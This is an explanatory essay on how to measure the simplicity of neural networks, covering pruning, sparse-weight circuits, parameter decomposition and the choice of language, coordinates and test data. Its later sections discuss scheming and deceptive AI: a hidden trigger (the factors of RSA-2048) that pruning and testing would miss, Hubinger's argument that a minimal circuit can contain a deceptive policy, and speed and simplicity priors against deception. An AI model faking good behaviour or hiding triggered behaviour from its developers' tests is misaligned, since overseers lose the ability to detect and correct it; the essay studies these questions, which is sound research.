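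This network has two neurons and ten non-zero weights, five to write the features and five to read them. A network with a separate neuron for each feature has three neurons and six non-zero weights. Both networks represent the same features, but the first is simpler if we count neurons and the second is simpler if we count weights.

Pruning also can't separate the features in the first network. Deleting its second neuron leaves features 2 and 3 with the same activity, −0.5, so the next layer can no longer distinguish them. In the network with separate neurons, deleting a neuron removes exactly one feature. A network with many features in superposition may therefore be hard to prune even if each input involves only a few of them.

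### Training with few weights

If superposition makes circuits hard to isolate, one remedy is to discourage it during training. Gao and colleagues did this in their sparse language models by limiting the number of non-zero weights, because a neuron with few connections can't easily spread a feature over many others.

The researchers trained transformers on Python code, most of them with eight layers. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from 100% to its target over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so a weight could become non-zero again if its update made it large enough. In most places in the network, the researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations.

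The models kept one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction of the next token based on the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to learn common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million non-zero weights of the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues accept the table because its role is easy to understand, but counting only the sparse weights leaves out much of the model's description.

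Each of their 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their trained masks switch nodes on or off, where a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared channels. For each model and task, they ran 256 searches with different settings and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Trained masks gave far smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

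They measure interpretability by the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. An edge is a non-zero weight between two of the remaining nodes. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's by this count.

Part of this gap may come from the way edges are counted. The search removes nodes, not individual weights, so every non-zero weight between two surviving nodes counts, whether or not it matters. If 100 nodes feed into 100 others, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them. Many of these might be removable, but the method doesn't test them individually. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly. The factor of 16 shows that their method isolates circuits much more easily in sparse models, but the number of edges the dense model needs could be closer to the sparse model's.

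The circuits seem to contain what the tasks need, because performance on a task collapsed when Gao and colleagues deleted its circuit and kept the rest of the network. They also studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. From the circuit for closing brackets, they predicted the failure on long lists. They also predicted that stray open brackets in an earlier comment would cause errors, and such a comment did make the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one.

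Even these circuits aren't fully separate from the rest of the model. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, of which the task uses 9. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, of which the circuit's description includes only 4. Some nodes also respond to several unrelated things, though less than in dense models. So even when the circuit for a task is small, each of its parts can have a complicated role in the model.

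The size of the circuit also depends on how a method switches nodes off. A method can freeze a node at its average value or replace its value with one taken at random from other text. Gao and colleagues found the second test much harder to pass. Comparing pairs of prompts and replacing only what differs between them is more lenient than either. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so this method misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

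With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Adding zero weights while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. By description length, however, this second change makes the model as a whole more complex, because the non-zero weights can be in more places. For 0.9 million non-zero weights, increasing the total from 7.4 million to 475 million raises the number of bits needed to specify each one's position from about 4.4 to 10.5.

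Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Like the rising LLC estimates for Pythia, this suggests that better language models may also be more complex.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

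They therefore also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that the two models store some information in corresponding ways.

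### Splitting weights instead of deleting them

Parameter decomposition leaves the dense network unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. A part can involve every weight in a layer, so this approach can in principle separate features that share neurons.

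For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its weights are written here row by row, with a semicolon between the rows:

W = [3, −1; 3, 1] = [1, 1; 2, 2] + [2, −2; 1, −1]

Suppose that every input has either x1 = x2 or x1 = −x2. In the first case, the second part outputs zero and the first part produces the whole output. In the second case, the roles are reversed. Deleting any of the four weights in W changes an output in both cases, so pruning removes none of them. The decomposition gives two rank-one parts, and each input needs only one of them.

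All three requirements are necessary, as the alternatives show:

| Way of splitting W | Rank of each part | Parts needed per input |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 2 | 1 |
| One part for each weight | 1 | 4 |
| The two parts above | 1 | 1 |

The best split also depends on the data. The input (1, 0) needs both parts, so if such inputs were common, the decomposition would lose its advantage.

In the two-input example, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.5, 0.5) each consist of a single rank-one part. Splitting B into (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) would only increase the number of parts needed per input. A and B are therefore equally simple by this measure, whereas pruning favours A. The measure doesn't penalise a mechanism for reading several inputs, as long as it always uses them in the same combination.

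Braun and colleagues (2025) developed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It estimates how much each part contributes to the output on a given input, and trains the parts so that the few that contribute most can reproduce that output. A separate penalty favours low-rank parts. They describe the goal as minimising a "mechanistic description length", which in effect measures the complexity of the parts an input uses instead of the whole network. In toy models with known mechanisms, the method recovered features from superposition and identified a mechanism spread over several layers.

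The method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which learns how far each part can be switched off on a given input and tests this by switching parts off at random. It recovered the known mechanisms more accurately and worked on slightly larger models. Success on toy models shows that the approach can separate mechanisms that pruning can't, but it is weaker evidence about large language models, where nobody knows the correct decomposition in advance.

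### Several smallest circuits

Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit may not have a unique answer. Consider a network that outputs "yes" if at least one of four inputs is on. It has four hidden neurons, each connected to two inputs:

| Neuron | Active if |
|---|---|
| a | x1 or x2 is on |
| b | x3 or x4 is on |
| c | x1 or x3 is on |
| d | x2 or x4 is on |

The output is "yes" if any neuron is active. Neurons a and b are enough to compute the function, and so are c and d. No single neuron is enough, so both pairs are smallest circuits, and they share no neurons. If we delete individual first-layer weights instead of whole neurons, each input needs only one of its two connections, which gives 2⁴ = 16 equally small sets of weights. The output depends on all four inputs, so the minimal feature set is unique, but the function does not determine which circuit counts as the mechanism.

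Deleting a and b leaves the network working perfectly, because c and d take over. The deletion test that Gao and colleagues used would so show that neither circuit is necessary. The circuits they found were necessary by this test, which makes a complete backup elsewhere in the network unlikely. The test doesn't rule out other circuits of the same size that share some nodes with the ones they found.

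This ambiguity also occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. To choose among them, a researcher needs another criterion, such as how the network behaves when parts of it fail.

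Finding even one smallest circuit can be very hard. In the example, each neuron covers a group of inputs, and the circuit's neurons must together cover all four. With many inputs and arbitrary groups, finding the fewest neurons that cover every input is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Repeatedly adding the neuron that covers the most uncovered inputs can produce a circuit roughly ln n times the size of the smallest one for n inputs, or about seven times for 1,000 inputs. No efficient method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless all NP problems have efficient solutions.

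*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi et al., 2024) proves that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for ordinary layered networks, and so are several kinds of approximation. These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. But Gao and colleagues had to remove superfluous nodes by hand after hundreds of automated searches, so the circuit sizes they report are upper limits on the minimum.

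## What every definition of simplicity has to assume

Whether one circuit is smaller than another depends on what we count and which inputs the circuits must work on. Other definitions of simplicity require similar choices, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two networks. This suggests that no network is simple in an absolute sense. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, uses the term "simplicity realism" for the opposite view, that simplicity is an objective property which the various measures all track imperfectly. Carlsmith has the impression that the measures often agree, but says this could have many explanations and prefers not to assume realism.

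### The choice of language

The argument from language has three premises:

1. A description has a length only in some language.
2. For any two objects with different descriptions, some language reverses which of them has the shorter one.
3. Nothing about the objects makes one language the right one.

The first premise is true by definition. The second may seem to conflict with the invariance theorem, which concerns universal languages, meaning those that can express every program. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that for every x

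|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that a program written in V also runs in U if one puts an interpreter for V in front of it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

However, c can be larger than the difference between two networks. Suppose network P takes 5,000 bits in U, network Q takes 5,200, and c is 1,000. In V, P could take as many as 6,000 bits and Q as few as 4,200. The ranking is guaranteed to be the same in U and V only if the two networks differ by more than 2c, which is 2,000 bits here.

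*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that we can always construct a universal language that reverses the complexity order of two given strings. For example, we could modify U so that the single digit 0 stands for Q and every other program starts with an extra 1. Q then takes one bit and P takes 5,001.

The best reply challenges the third premise. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that "reasonable" languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace*'s text is practically a definite number. The rigged language fails this standard because its interpreter must contain a description of Q, which makes c about 5,200 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes Kolmogorov complexity as an absolute and objective measure of the information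 in an object, although it also allows for the constant.

This reply works well for large differences. For example, pruning 99% of a million random-looking 8-bit weights saves nearly 8 million bits, and the pruned network would have the shorter description in any reasonable language. But the output tables that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied have only 128 bits, so a constant of a few hundred bits is larger than the whole table. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this a fundamental problem for short sequences, since any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

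The reply also needs a definition of "reasonable". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of a reference machine one of the field's outstanding problems. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing how to encode programs, and suggests that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is.

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to the measures that researchers use, because those measures aren't based on universal languages. For a rank-one matrix, for example, the gap between the number of non-zero entries and the length of a low-rank code can grow without limit as the matrix gets larger.

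Searching for short programs doesn't settle the ranking either. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains that one can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has printed the string so far. But a shorter program that is still running might print it later, so in general nobody can tell when the search is over. If the shortest programs found so far for P and Q have 5,000 and 5,200 bits, Q may still be the simpler one.

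Some researchers therefore treat the architecture as the language. The weights are the program, and the function is what the program produces. Carlsmith's distinction between two kinds of simplicity shows why this is appealing. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to encode the algorithm. He mostly relies on the second because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and it measures a resource that training has to work with. He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, and the network's size after pruning is one obvious candidate.

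But an architecture of fixed size isn't a universal language, so a function's measured simplicity can differ by any amount between two architectures. For example, one function might copy each of 1,000 inputs to the corresponding output, while another copies only the first ten and sets the other 990 outputs to zero. A single fully connected layer needs 1,000 non-zero weights for the first function and 10 for the second. A single convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position, needs only one weight for the first function but can't compute the second. We can therefore use parameter simplicity to compare solutions within one architecture, but not to decide whether a function is simple in itself.

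### The choice of coordinates

The two-input example shows how much depends on the way we write the inputs. We can replace x1 and x2 with their normalised sum and difference:

s = (x1 + x2)/√2, d = (x1 − x2)/√2

The model w1·x1 + w2·x2 then becomes u·s + v·d, where u = (w1 + w2)/√2 and v = (w1 − w2)/√2. Solution A = (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and B = (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.71, 0). Each still computes the same function, but B now has one non-zero weight and A has two.

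Changing units can also reverse a ranking. If we record x1 in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger and its weight must be ten times smaller. A is then (0.1, 0) and B is (0.05, 0.5).

The table shows which solution is simpler in each case:

| Measure | Original inputs | Sum and difference | x1 in smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero weights | A | B | A |
| Sum of absolute weights | tie | B | A |
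| Sum of squared weights | B | B | A |
| LLC | tie | tie | tie |

Only the LLC gives the same result every time, and that result is a tie. Suppose a definition uses only the weights and the training data, and its scores don't depend on the coordinates. Let z1 = (x1 + x2)/2 and z2 = x2. On the training data, z1 and z2 are identical, just as x1 and x2 were. B's output is z1, so its weights in these coordinates are (1, 0), the same as A's in the original coordinates. The definition must therefore give A and B the same score. If a definition uses only the weights and the training data but ranks one network above the other, it must favour some coordinates over others.

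Choosing what to count raises the same problem. Suppose a layer has 12 attention heads with 64 channels each. One model uses a single channel in every head, and another uses all 64 channels of one head. The first is simpler if we count channels (12 against 64), but the second is simpler if we count heads (1 against 12). The example of three features in two neurons had a similar conflict between counting neurons and counting weights.

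The best reply is that the non-linear functions in a network make some coordinates special. Without them, one can rotate the activity of a hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next layer, so individual neurons have no special role. ReLU generally prevents this. If two neurons receive the totals (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the totals first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The only invertible linear changes that give the same result before or after ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Such rescaling can change raw flatness without changing what the network computes, but neither operation changes the number of non-zero weights.

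This seems a good defence of counting weights around ReLU neurons, but it doesn't cover the whole network. It doesn't apply to the two-input model, which has no non-linear function. In an attention head, one matrix reads information from the text and another writes the result, with no non-linear function between them, so one can rotate the channels inside the head without changing the output. Such a rotation can change the number of non-zero weights, so the function doesn't determine that number. Superposition limits the defence further, because a network can store its features in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

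Another reason to favour particular coordinates is that training uses them. With the original inputs, gradient descent from zero ends at B. With x1 in the smaller units, it moves the first weight ten times as far as the second and ends at about (0.099, 0.0099), which is (0.99, 0.01) in the original units and almost the same as A. Units therefore affect which solution training finds as well as how we score it. The coordinates in which training takes its steps are the right ones for predicting its outcome, but not necessarily for judging whether the resulting function is simple.

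### The choice of data and tolerance

Pruned size, circuit size and minimal feature sets all describe the smallest thing that still works, which depends on the test inputs and the accepted loss. The earlier example of a rare class generalises. If a network needs some behaviour on a share q of the inputs, and losing it raises the loss on those inputs by Δ, a search for the smallest adequate network can drop it whenever

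q·Δ ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. With Δ = 10 and ε = 0.02, this includes any single behaviour that the network needs on fewer than one input in 500. Rarer behaviours can disappear in large numbers. If each matters on one input in 100,000, the same tolerance allows the loss of 200 of them.

Pruning can remove a behaviour that never occurs in the test data without lowering the test score. A comment on Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives the extreme example of a model that behaves perfectly on every input its developers can produce but causes a catastrophe when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factorise. No test set would contain the trigger, so pruning would remove the weights behind the harmful behaviour as unused, and the measured size would be that of a harmless network.

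One reply is that a measure can depend on the data without being arbitrary. The smallest circuit for closing Python brackets is well defined once we specify the prompts and the tolerance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a language model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Such tests make claims about a specified task more reliable, but they can't extend those claims to inputs outside the task.

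We could make the measure independent of the test data by requiring the smaller network to give the same output as the original on every possible input. For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, there are 2^784 possible inputs, and almost all of them look like static. The original network's answers to static may be arbitrary, but the smaller network would have to reproduce them all. The measure would then depend mostly on inputs that nobody cares about.

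### Simple because training favours it

Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", which equates being simple with having a high prior probability (the probability assigned before seeing any evidence). His example is a murder in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about a half, so one bit of evidence is enough to establish it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable, so it needs more bits. If we call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason alone, the claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable is true by definition.

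The same can happen with neural networks. Suppose we define the complexity of a function f as −log2 P(f), where P(f) is the probability that training produces f. Training then favours simple functions no matter which functions it tends to produce. If it produced the same very intricate function half the time, that function would have a complexity of one bit.

To avoid circular reasoning, we need a measure of simplicity that we can apply without knowing what training favours. Lempel–Ziv complexity is one such measure because its definition doesn't involve networks. The claim that networks with random weights tend to compute functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity could therefore have been false, and the tendency does weaken in deep tanh networks whose random weights vary widely. Carlsmith finds experiments that sample random weights more substantive than the theoretical bound on how often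 such weights produce a given function, though he hasn't studied the bound in depth and notes that Mingard considers it non-trivial.

A definition can make one claim circular and still be useful for another. If "simple" means common among networks with random weights, random networks tend to be simple by definition, but the claim that stochastic gradient descent finds simple functions is still informative, because it might have found rare ones. Likewise, Watanabe's theory already implies that a Bayesian learner favours a low LLC among equally accurate solutions, but we need evidence to tell whether such solutions also have short descriptions or small circuits.

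Carlsmith also warns against confusing the probability of a class with the simplicity of its members. Suppose that training produces one particular simple function with probability 2^−20, and each of 2^100 complicated functions with probability 2^−110. Together, the complicated functions have a probability of 2^−10, about a thousand times that of the simple one, although each is far less likely. This distinction matters for a common argument that training will produce schemers, Carlsmith's term for models that fake good behaviour to gain power. The argument is based on the large number of goals that could lead to scheming. That may show that the class of schemers is large, but it doesn't show that any single schemer is simple.

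### Small programs and fast programs

A program's length does not determine how fast it runs. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes the length of a program, its running time, the size of an equivalent Boolean circuit, and the depth of that circuit. A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates connected without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

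A lookup table for 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million entries, so computing it usually takes a very large circuit. But the circuit can be shallow, because its depth only has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Limiting a circuit's size limits both its computation and its description, because each gate acts only once and has to be specified.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), another post by Hubinger, illustrates the conflict with perfect spheres bouncing around in a box. In the training data, spheres mostly collide with their close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions, which takes 499,500 checks per step for 1,000 spheres. A program that stores a list of ten neighbours for each sphere needs at most 10,000 checks, so it is faster, but the lists make it longer. It also fails as soon as the spheres mix. Hubinger grants that training data with enough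 mixing would rule out the faster program.

He also cites double descent as evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits the data, because test error tends to peak at about the size where networks can just fit all their training examples. A commenter replies that these experiments usually vary a network's width, which barely affects how many steps it performs in sequence. The evidence then counts against small networks but not against fast ones. It also comes from networks that were small from the start of training, so it doesn't count against pruning a large network after training.

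### Could the smallest circuit contain an unwanted optimiser?

*Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (Christiano, 2018) examines whether simplicity guarantees good behaviour, since a circuit with nothing superfluous might seem to have no room for hidden plans. A "daemon" here is a program that plans towards goals of its own and does its assigned task only because that serves those goals, so it may stop doing the task if circumstances change.

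Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that uses all programs and gives the most weight to short ones. A short program can run enough computation to contain a planner. But he suspected that the smallest circuit for a task is safe. A daemon has to work out whether doing the task serves its goals, and during training the answer is always yes, so a circuit that does the task without this reasoning should be smaller.

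This intuition is hard to prove because "daemon" has no exact definition, and the planning may be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient method can separate them. Christiano also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour short descriptions as well as little computation.

Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can be unsafe after all. His argument needs two assumptions:

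1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average first searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image, given these training examples".
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, meaning one that generalises in a harmful way.

He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. Average performance on the combined task is the same as average performance on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the random pick is the bad task. Minimising the outer circuit doesn't prevent this, because the quickest way to search for a policy may well find one that is short and easy to reach instead of the one that runs fastest.

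A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception or the fact that the circuit performs a search. The reasoning would still be valid if "deceptive" were replaced with any other property. The proof turns a statement about a set of tasks into a statement about one task, so its conclusion depends on whether the assumptions are true. Hubinger agrees that the proof is general and says the story about search is meant to make the assumptions plausible.

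Another commenter doubts the first assumption, asking why the smallest circuit wouldn't contain the right policies ready-made. Hubinger answers that stored policies take up more space as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If the algorithm takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 1,000, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter concedes that a plain lookup table would lose but still expects a collection of good shortcuts to beat a general search.

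Even if both assumptions hold, the result shows only that some task has an unsafe smallest circuit. It doesn't show that such tasks are common or that a pruned network is likely to contain a hidden planner. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size rather than searching for the smallest circuit. Hubinger concludes only that penalising computation can't be a complete safeguard. The opposite claim, that the fastest program for a task is not deceptive if the task doesn't require deception, is also unproven, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* still presents it as a conjecture.

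*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that combining the two criteria would help. It compares an honest program, which stores an approximation of the intended goal, with two deceptive ones. The first deceptive program checks whether it is still in training, which makes it longer and slower than the honest one. The second stores only a very simple goal and works out on every run that doing the task will serve that goal. This program is shorter than the honest one but slower. Suppose the honest program has 10,000 bits and takes 1,000 steps, while the second deceptive program has 9,900 bits and takes 3,000 steps. The combined criterion favors the honest program if it counts each step as more than 0.05 bits.

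The post suggests, based on what it calls a vague intuition, that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out again. This advantage could disappear if a program can remember its conclusions from one run to the next. One commenter also doubts the comparison's assumption that training produces a general planner separate from its goals.

Carlsmith thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty anyway to understand the world, so its goal only has to point to a concept it already has. If it has 2^50 concepts, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest scheming goal would save at most about 50 parameters compared with a typical goal, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. He expects the details to be tricky.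 Kolmogorov expected program lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, so if we measured simplicity by program length, a change of language could reverse a 50-bit difference.
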